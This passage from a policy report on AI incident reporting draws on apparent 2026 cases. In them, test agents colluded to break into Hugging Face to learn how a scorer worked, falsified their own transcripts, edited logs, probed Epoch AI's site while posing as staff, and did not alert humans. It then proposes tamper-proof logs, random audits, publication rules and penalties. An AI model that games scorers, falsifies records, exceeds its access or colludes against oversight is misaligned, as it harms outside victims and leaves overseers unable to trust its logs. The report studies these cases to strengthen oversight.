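*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000.

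The investigators received a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use the model either.

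OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much of the attack these covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had supplied contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

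The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI at first went ahead with the existing set, saying a complete one would take substantial extra time to assemble, but it supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators matched 99 of a new random sample of 100 messages to an agent in the enlarged set, although some transcripts lacked part of the agent's activity.

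The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A less willing developer could have stopped at 285, and the investigators could only have mentioned the gap.

### What the investigators found

The investigation clarified why the agents attacked. Their task in the test was to break into software through a specified weakness, which the test's designers estimate is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, instead describes the apparent goal as obtaining the solution to the test.

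The difference affects how a developer can prevent further cheating. If the agents cheated to get the answers, the developer could hide the answers better. If they cheated because the tasks were impossible, it would also need to remove those tasks and train its models to give up when a task can't be done.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board joined it. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. An intermediary therefore cannot rely on agents to report each other.

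The investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that was also behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. An intermediary could reduce this risk by using another developer's model and having people read a random sample of the original passages.

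A developer's account can also be checked against outside records. According to SC Media, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs and from records on an intermediate server the agents had used. The article's researchers separately found two public stores of the agents' files and retrieved 510 of 544 items. Those files covered less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour attack, so they could confirm details but not the whole account.

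### What a compulsory investigation could have asked

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their attempts at concealment, their collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident.

The agreement excluded from the investigators' work the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

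The investigators' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own, published the same day, is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

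Some interviews touched on excluded subjects. Several researchers said that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, and one said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An investigation with legal powers could have followed up both points and asked:

- What did OpenAI's staff notice in May, whom did they tell, and why did testing continue?
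- Which safeguards failed, and had anyone switched off monitoring?
- What did the agents do inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July?
- Did agents use the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face?
- Did training encourage them to join each other's unauthorised projects?
- Do OpenAI's repairs work?

The question about monitoring is based on *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. It cites one anonymous source who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link between the disconnection and the attack, and OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies but did not identify any. An investigator with access to the system settings could settle the matter.

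METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggests legislation if developers refuse to grant the level of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States.

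Consent has advantages. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms less than two weeks after the company traced the attack to its agents, and its researchers answered questions during a busy period. Employees compelled to cooperate might speak only through lawyers. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about deterring developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

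An intermediary could start with what the developer offers and use its powers only to get what the developer refuses. Without those powers, the parties may have to negotiate the scope of a review, even when one of them is a public body. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, plans to have METR review malicious activity by agents in one of the institute's tests, but the two were still working out the scope when the institute announced the plan.

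Some promised repairs are easier for an outsider to check than others. After the attack, the software company JFrog issued a new version of the program that the agents had exploited, and its customers can test that version. After the false police tip, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Checking that claim would require giving the old and new models the same tasks many times and comparing how often each misbehaves.

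### Logs that agents cannot alter

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In some of these, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents falsified entries to fool the scorer, and the investigators found little sign of intent to deceive people. A false entry misleads any investigator who relies on it, regardless of why the agent wrote it.

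Agents also edited log files on the machines they were working on. These edits did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Developers should therefore send logs immediately to a system that no agent has permission to enter and that accepts additions but not changes.

Separate storage would not have prevented the falsified commands, because they were already false when the system recorded them. Detecting them requires a second record made elsewhere, such as a log of the traffic leaving the agent's machine. If the transcript shows a harmless command at the same moment that the traffic log shows a connection to an unfamiliar server, the investigator can examine that command more closely.

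A developer could also send the intermediary a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. This is a short code calculated from the logs, and changing any character in them would almost certainly change the code. The intermediary could then detect later changes without holding the logs, though a matching fingerprint would not show that the original entries were true.

A legal duty to preserve evidence should start at the first specific suspicion, before the developer knows whether it has a reportable incident, because evidence may be altered before anyone copies it. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

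Developers also need to keep their logs for a long time. In September Anthropic disclosed a break-in from January that its first review had missed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). A developer that deleted its logs after six months could not have found the break-in. Keeping logs for at least two years would be safer for runs in which an agent contacted an outside system.

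### Tracing an agent to its developer

An organisation that finds strange activity in its server logs often cannot tell whose agent caused it. Even OpenAI took about ten days after the agents escaped to trace the attack to its own testing through system logs, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*.

Outsiders have less information to work with. Transluce found apparent hacking attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. According to the Associated Press, the attempts resembled activity Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also includes a set of newspaper searches whose model and operator are unknown.

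An intermediary could send the times and addresses from such a case to every frontier developer and require each to search its records of outside connections, so the affected organisation would not have to guess whom to ask. If no developer reported a match, the agent could belong to a business that uses a developer's model or runs a downloadable one. A developer might also have missed or concealed a match, so the intermediary would need the power to check the developers' logs itself.

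### Incidents that nobody reported

All of these checks start from a report or a known event. Finding unreported incidents requires a separate search, which should not depend on the developer's judgement of what looks suspicious.

In a random log audit, the intermediary chooses which runs to check. It could concentrate on runs in which agents contacted outside systems, since these are the most likely to have harmed someone. If one in 1,000 such runs contained a reportable incident, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one incident. If the rate were one in a million, the sample would need about three million runs for the same chance.

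The cost depends on how closely someone reads each run. The METR and Redwood investigation used about $300 of computing per transcript. At that rate, checking 3,000 runs would cost about $900,000. But its transcripts were exceptionally long, and the investigators searched them for many kinds of behaviour, so a routine audit should cost much less.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. How well they find unreported incidents will depend on whether the auditor can choose and read logs. An auditor that reads only policies and procedures could confirm that a developer has a reporting process but would not find a message that an agent sent to the wrong police department. Annual audits are also too slow for emergency response, so random checks should continue through the year.

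Affected parties can report what the developer missed if they notice it. According to the Associated Press, the Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate. Outside researchers found that agents linked to OpenAI had used at least ten other websites as message boards, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activity, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. If each notice included the intermediary's address, recipients could send in their own records and say whether the developer's description matched.

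Employees can point to incidents that neither an audit nor an affected party would find, such as an alert that a manager told them to ignore. The intermediary should use a tip to decide which records to request, then base its finding on those records, since an employee may have seen only part of what happened.

### Two accounts of the same event

In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI and the AI safety company Trajectory Labs each published an account of the same tests. Trajectory Labs had asked agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrator passwords and restricted records, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

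Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours, and some posed as Epoch employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Epoch learned the next day who was running the test. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but some agents still reached the real one. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

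Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs held different evidence. Epoch could see what reached its servers, and its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs knew what it had told the agents and which model it had used. It said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not independently verify this. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had not asked Epoch's permission and had taken too few precautions.

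An intermediary could rely most on the points that both sets of records support. It would still need to examine Epoch's access logs to confirm that no private data leaked, and the testing company's or Google's records to confirm which model was involved. The agents were also unusually conspicuous, which made it easier for Epoch to notice them. A single agent that logged in once with a stolen password might have left nothing that anyone would investigate.

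### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can help estimate how many incidents appear on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in a year. An independent sample finds 15, and 10 of those are among the 20 that the developer reported. The developer therefore reported 10 of the 15 incidents in the sample, or about 67%. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the estimated total is:

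20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another five. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate considerably. The estimated total would have been 37.5 with an overlap of eight, and 25 with an overlap of 12.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's chance of appearing in the sample does not depend on whether the developer reported it. Large, obvious incidents can break this assumption because both sides find them easily. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated reporting rate too high. Suppose another 20 incidents left so few traces that neither side could have found them. The lists would be the same, but the true total would be 50 and the reporting rate 40%.

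The method can also overstate the number of missing incidents. If the auditor deliberately searches where the developer's monitoring is weakest, the overlap will be too small. Failing to match records of the same incident has the same effect. Epoch described three events in October, and if a developer reported them as one, an auditor might not recognise that the records overlapped.

The METR and Redwood investigators used similar reasoning when they traced random messages back to the transcripts they came from. They sampled from one message board, so they could not measure activity by agents that communicated only elsewhere. A random log audit likewise cannot find an incident that left no trace in the logs.

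Random sampling still provides a better second list than complaints from affected parties. A complaint often leads the developer to investigate and report the same incident, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the developer's reporting look more complete than it is.

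## What is published, and when

The affected party, other developers and the public need different information from an incident report. One public document cannot serve them all, because a detail that helps an engineer close a security gap can also help an attacker exploit it.

### Four outputs

No AI law described here separates these uses. The table is a proposal based on the two-tier definition and the staged timetable set out earlier.

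| Output | What it contains | Who releases it | What may be withheld, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning to the affected party | Systems and times involved; accounts the agent used; whether the activity has stopped; a contact | The developer, within 24 hours of a specific suspicion; the intermediary if the developer fails to | The suspected cause, until the initial report; never the developer's name |
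| Technical notice to other developers | The weakness; the software involved; how to search for the problem and fix it | The intermediary, within a day if the danger continues | Names, until the public record appears, or permanently for near misses; working attacks, permanently |
| Public incident record | Developer; dates of the event, its discovery and the report; effects; which statements the intermediary has confirmed | The intermediary, 30 days after the initial report | An unrepaired weakness, for up to 90 days; trade secrets, for up to two years; personal data, permanently |
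| Periodic statistics | Incidents and near misses by type; time to discovery; number of runs screened | The intermediary, every six months | Near-miss figures that would expose one developer, until later periods can be added to them |

In the accounting firm example, suppose the agent found the password in a file that the testing software had left readable. The firm would learn within a day which account to lock. Every developer using that software would then receive a notice to check the same file, with the firm's name left out. A month later, the public could read that the developer's agent had opened 15 files and that the developer had at first reported 12.

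The developer should see a draft of the public entry and be able to correct but not veto it. The affected party should also get a few days' notice, since staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Under the staged timetable, OpenAI's initial report would have been due by 15 August and the public entry by 14 September, nine days before the prime minister revealed the case.

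Police or security agencies may have good reasons to ask for more time. American securities rules offer a model. To delay announcing a serious cyberattack on grounds of national security or public safety, a listed company needs the US Attorney General to confirm the risk in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days.

For technical notices, an intermediary could copy the Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use shared information. The Forum hopes to admit other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments. The Forum warns in its brief that information without context or priority overwhelms recipients, so each notice should begin with how urgent it is and what to check.

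Volunteers already compile public records of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and similar projects, from submissions by members of the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that these records often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. An official record could add what only the developer knows, such as when its staff first noticed the problem.

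### What the laws publish

The state laws keep individual reports secret and provide for anonymous annual summaries.

| Instrument | Individual incident reports | Public or legislative summary |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Exempt from public records requests | Annual, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Exempt | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Exempt | Annual, by 1 January 2029 |
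| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Confidential | None required |

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The state's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reason given in the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no end date, even though this reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem.

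The annual summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents the office has reviewed. The statute requires the office only to send the summaries to the Legislature and the governor, although the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) describes the office as publishing them. The public will probably be able to read them, since the register entry in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a space for a link to each one.

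The first summary may list almost no incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting as high, and the office has already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below it. Yet the governor's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited outside platforms. An official count of zero for the same year would be accurate under the statute, but it would badly mislead anyone who did not know how the statute defines an incident.

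The summary could also show zero incidents even if members of the public had reported some. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites anyone to submit an incident confidentially, but the law requires the office to review only the developers' reports, and the summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. It would be more informative if it also gave the number of reports received from each group and how many fell below the threshold.

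Newsom's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, but his announcement does not mention changing what the state publishes.

New York's summary may include more, because the New York State Legislature allows the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, to add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Illinois gives its emergency management agency the same freedom. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires developers to report incidents to that agency and to the attorney general within 72 hours.

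Illinois has the most extensive audit requirements. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions, and the state receives the same redacted copy. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but does not directly cover whether the developer filed the incident reports the law requires.

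In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect confidential information from developers. Neither the Act nor the Code obliges the office to publish incident reports or an annual count. Signatories to the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to manage systemic risks, but these summaries are not incident reports.

Few other countries have much to publish. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

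### Anonymity among five companies

Removing a developer's name from a summary does little to hide its identity when only about five companies could have filed the report. For example, a summary might describe an unreleased model that found a previously unknown flaw in a web browser in March. If only two developers had models that capable at the time, and one of them had suspended its hacking tests that month, readers could infer that the other filed the report.

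The affected party can identify the developer too. An entry about a false homicide tip to an unnamed American police department in July 2026 might have kept the developer anonymous until October, when Anthropic disclosed its own case. An intermediary cannot take back a published description after a news story reveals which developer it is about.

Totals can also reveal confidential information. If the summary gives nine break-ins for the year, a developer that reported six knows that its rivals reported three. If only two companies reported any, each can work out the other's exact number. Statistical agencies often deal with this by withholding any figure to which fewer than three companies contributed. With five developers and several types of incident, that rule could blank out most of the table. Adding reports from other countries would not help much, because the same companies would have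 filed most of them.

Anonymity also harms developers that had no incident. If readers of a summary learn only that "a frontier developer" lost control of a model, they will also suspect the four companies that did not.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes anonymising some potentially damaging information to protect developers' reputations. That makes sense for near misses, where readers need to understand the weakness more than to know the developer's name. An intermediary could describe a weakness, without giving the date or model, once three developers have reported it, or after a year if fewer have. For serious incidents, the intermediary should name the developer, since the affected party often already knows the name and customers and courts have a legitimate interest in it.

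### Crash reports with the explanation blacked out

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which driver-assistance or self-driving software was running shortly before impact. It posts the reports online. Its first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas. It also listed 130 crashes involving vehicles with a higher level of automation.

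A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of each report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. For years Tesla claimed confidentiality for its written accounts, so readers could find the month, the city and the severity of the injuries but not what the car had done. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, left most of its accounts readable. This suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing its technology, although Tesla might say that its systems are easier to copy.

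The published data leave out what an engineer at another company would most want to read. They are mainly a list of crashes by manufacturer, the part most likely to mislead. NHTSA warns that it does not adjust the figures for the number of cars on the road or the distance they travel, and that companies whose cars automatically transmit crash data learn of more crashes. Tesla's cars do this, so its 273 reported crashes partly reflect better monitoring.

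An AI law could list facts that no developer may withhold, including what the agent did, which kind of safeguard failed and how the developer found out. To withhold anything else, the developer would have to mark the exact passage and explain the harm that publishing it would cause. SB 53 already has a similar rule for safety frameworks and other documents that developers must publish. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

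### Device reports kept out of the public database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of medical device malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This "alternative summary reporting" saved work for the manufacturers and the FDA, but the summaries went into a separate database that the public could not search.

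In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. The public database, MAUDE, showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 more malfunction reports. A surgeon who searched the public record before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its past data, covering about 5.7 million incidents over two decades.

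The quarterly batches of near misses proposed earlier could go wrong in the same way, because they would also summarize routine events outside the public record. An event that looks routine on its own can look serious when there are 10,000 like it. The intermediary should therefore publish the total in each category, even when it withholds the descriptions, and state in the public record what it has left out. If a type of near miss becomes much more common, the intermediary should be able to require individual reports of it. Outside researchers should also be able to study the batches under a confidentiality agreement, because the stapler reporting went wrong even though the FDA's own staff had access to the reports throughout.

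### Secrets, weaknesses and unfair comparisons

Trade secrets are a real but narrow concern. The date of a break-in or the number of files an agent read reveals nothing about how to build a model. Details of training methods might, and explaining why an agent misbehaved may require them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to industries in which independent auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. An intermediary could do the same, reporting that a training method contributed to an incident, without describing the method. It could also draw on outside experts, since Newsom has signed SB 813, the framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

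Publication of weaknesses that others could exploit should be delayed until a fixed date. Otherwise, a developer could keep a weakness secret by leaving it unrepaired. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Models are harder to repair than ordinary software, because retraining can take months and may not work, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. So after 90 days, the public entry should describe the kind of failure but leave out the instructions for reproducing it.

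Comparisons between companies are the hardest to get right, because raw counts would favour a developer that barely searches its logs.

The intermediary can divide the number of incidents by the number of runs the developer actually screened. Suppose two developers each have a million runs in a year that contact outside systems. Developer A screens 900,000 of them and finds 30 incidents, and Developer B screens 200,000 and finds 10. Their rates are:

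A: 30 / 0.9 million ≈ 33 incidents per million runs

B: 10 / 0.2 million = 50 incidents per million runs

A has three times as many incidents as B but a lower rate. Because the numbers are small, A's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 48, and B's from about 24 to 92. These ranges overlap, so the figures would not prove that B's agents behave worse. The intermediary should publish the ranges with the rates.

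The calculation also assumes that both developers screen runs at random and are equally good at spotting incidents. If B screens only its riskiest runs, its rate will look too high. Random audits can partly correct for this by showing how many incidents each developer's screening missed. It would also help to publish the share of incidents that each developer found before anyone else did, since a developer that searches thoroughly will score well on it.

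### When a company must speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make a company speak, so developers could use it to challenge a reporting law. The most relevant recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general, who had to publish the reports. Companies had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules on them. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that they made companies take positions on politically contested questions, so the state had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling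 interest, which it probably could not do. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

An incident report is different mainly because it contains facts that somebody can check, such as "An agent logged in to this server at 2.14 am with this password", while whether a post is hate speech is partly a matter of opinion. Courts apply a more lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, when the government requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services.

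Sending the report to an intermediary weakens the objection but is not enough to defeat it. AB 587's reports also went to an official first. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court considered a California law requiring online businesses to assess how their products might harm children. The court said the First Amendment applied even though those reports would stay confidential. By contrast, in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a requirement that investment managers report their holdings to the securities regulator, stressing that the audience was the regulator and not the public.

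These decisions favour a form on which developers report events and leave the judgements to the intermediary. SB 53's form would need a small change, because it requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. For the deception category, a developer must state that its own model has shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". That statement is closer to the opinions at issue in *X Corp.* than a date or a log entry is. Developers could instead report whether the model altered its logs, and the intermediary could decide which category applies.

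The intermediary would then publish its findings in its own words and under its own name, with space for the developer to reply. A law that made the developer post a statement on its website would be legally riskier. A short list of dates and affected systems might pass the *Zauderer* test, but a statement that the developer's model endangers the public probably would not. No court has settled how these tests apply to AI incident reports, and a judge might find even the choice of what counts as an incident controversial. Lawmakers should therefore put the duty to report and the rules on publication in separate clauses and make them severable, as SB 53 does with its provisions, so reporting could continue if a court struck down the publication rules.

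## Penalties for late, missing and misleading reports

A developer can break a reporting duty in five ways. It can file late, file nothing, state something false, leave out a fact that changes the meaning of the rest, or fail to correct a report that turns out to be wrong. Under existing laws and bills, some of these violations could cost a developer $1 million or more, while others might cost nothing.

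### Five breaches

The table lists what an enforcing authority should have to prove for each breach. The penalties in the last column are a proposal, and no AI law described here arranges them this way.

| Breach | What the authority must prove | Does intent matter? | Penalty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late filing | When the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief, and when its report arrived | No | A daily fine for up to 30 days |
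| No filing | The event met the definition; the developer had the facts; it filed nothing | Not for the breach itself, but concealment raises the fine | A large fine tied to turnover |
| False statement | The statement was wrong on an important point, and the developer knew this or took too little care | Yes | Tied to turnover if deliberate; a modest fixed fine if careless |
| Misleading omission | The developer knew the missing fact when it filed, and the fact would have changed what a reader did | Yes | The same as for a false statement |
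| Failure to correct | When the developer learned of an important error, and that it did not correct it in time | Only knowledge of the error | A daily fine from the correction deadline |

Late filing is the easiest violation to prove. The intermediary's receipt shows when the report arrived, and the developer's tickets and messages show when its staff had the facts. In Illinois, the deadline starts running only once staff have those facts, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

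New York's wording is looser. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that had the facts on Monday but made its determination on Friday might argue that the 72 hours began on Friday. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the reasonable belief test with almost no effect, but adding "whichever is earlier" would make the law clearer.

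The law also needs to distinguish late reports from missing ones. Otherwise, a developer could stay silent until caught, file the next day and pay only the penalty for lateness. A report could count as missing if it is overdue when somebody else raises the incident, or if it is more than 30 days late. This rule would not punish a developer merely because the affected party spoke first. By OpenAI's account, it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents only after the victim had disclosed the attack, so under a 72-hour deadline, its report would have been on time until 23 July.

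The accounting firm example shows how an omission differs from a false statement. If the developer reports that its agent opened 12 files when it knows the agent opened 15, the report is false. If it correctly reports 15 files but omits that one of them listed the firm's passwords, every sentence is true, but the firm may not change its passwords.

Omissions are hard to prove when a form requires little information. The California and New York forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer could leave out the password list and still answer every question. If the form included a question about which credentials the agent had obtained, the developer would have to disclose the list, leave a visible gap or give a false answer.

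The state laws are weakest on failure to correct a report. Under both California and New York law, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so it appears to break no rule by leaving an error in place. Later knowledge also does not make a statement dishonest if it was honest when made.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI corrected its statement about the credentials on 29 September, 19 days after its first email. Whether this would have met the 72-hour correction deadline proposed earlier depends on when OpenAI learned of the error, which is unconfirmed. The correction would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the credentials on 28 September, but 14 days late if it had learned of them on 12 September.

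### What the laws and bills provide

"Not confirmed" in the table means that the point still needs checking against the legal text.

| Instrument | Maximum fine for a reporting failure | Companies liable to the fine | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | State attorney general only |
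| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Not confirmed | State attorney general only |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Tied to turnover; percentage not confirmed | Not confirmed | European Commission |
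| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | All frontier developers | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The California figures come from AGORA's copy of the statute, and the federal figures come from the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. New York's penalties are in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's are in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

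Both California and New York began with much higher maximum fines. New York's were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until the legislature cut them by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A California State Assembly analysis records that SB 53's maximum also started at $10 million.

In California and New York, frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must report incidents but face no fine under these clauses if they don't. This exemption would cover even a new company that had raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's reporting fine would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

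SB 53 may also fail to penalize some false incident reports. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A report that an agent opened 12 files when it actually opened 15 may not fall under either prohibition. The attorney general could argue that a report containing false facts does not meet the reporting requirement, but the statute leaves this unclear.

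The FRONTIER Act's main rule on false statements covers only the transparency reports that developers publish when they release a model. It would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying "a false impression", which would also cover many misleading omissions. The bill has no matching rule for incident reports. General federal law against lying to the government might cover some false reports, but extending the bill's rule to incident reports would be simpler.

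The bill is stricter about audits than about incident reports. After a verification organisation assesses one of the largest developers, the developer must report to the Commerce Department on the findings. A material omission from that report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no express penalty for the same omission from an incident report, although the incident report may be more urgent.

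Developers can also incur fines for breaking their own promises. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 makes the commitments in a large developer's safety framework legally binding. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If it promises that staff will review every alert within two days and one goes unread for two months, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million without proving that the alert concerned a reportable incident. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can lower their exposure by promising less.

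The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against these developers in August 2026. It can more easily prove that a report was late if the company has signed the Code of Practice, because the Code sets the deadlines. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show that it complies by other adequate means, so the Commission might first have to establish which deadline applied.

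Australia's penalties are still proposals. The government has promised high fines, according to ČT24, but has not announced any amounts. It will also consider changing criminal law to punish serious failures.

#### Fines for defying an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act's largest fines are for violating an order to suspend or restrict a model. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists these penalties separately from the $1 million a day for reporting failures, so a developer that only filed late would not face them.

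### Cases from other industries

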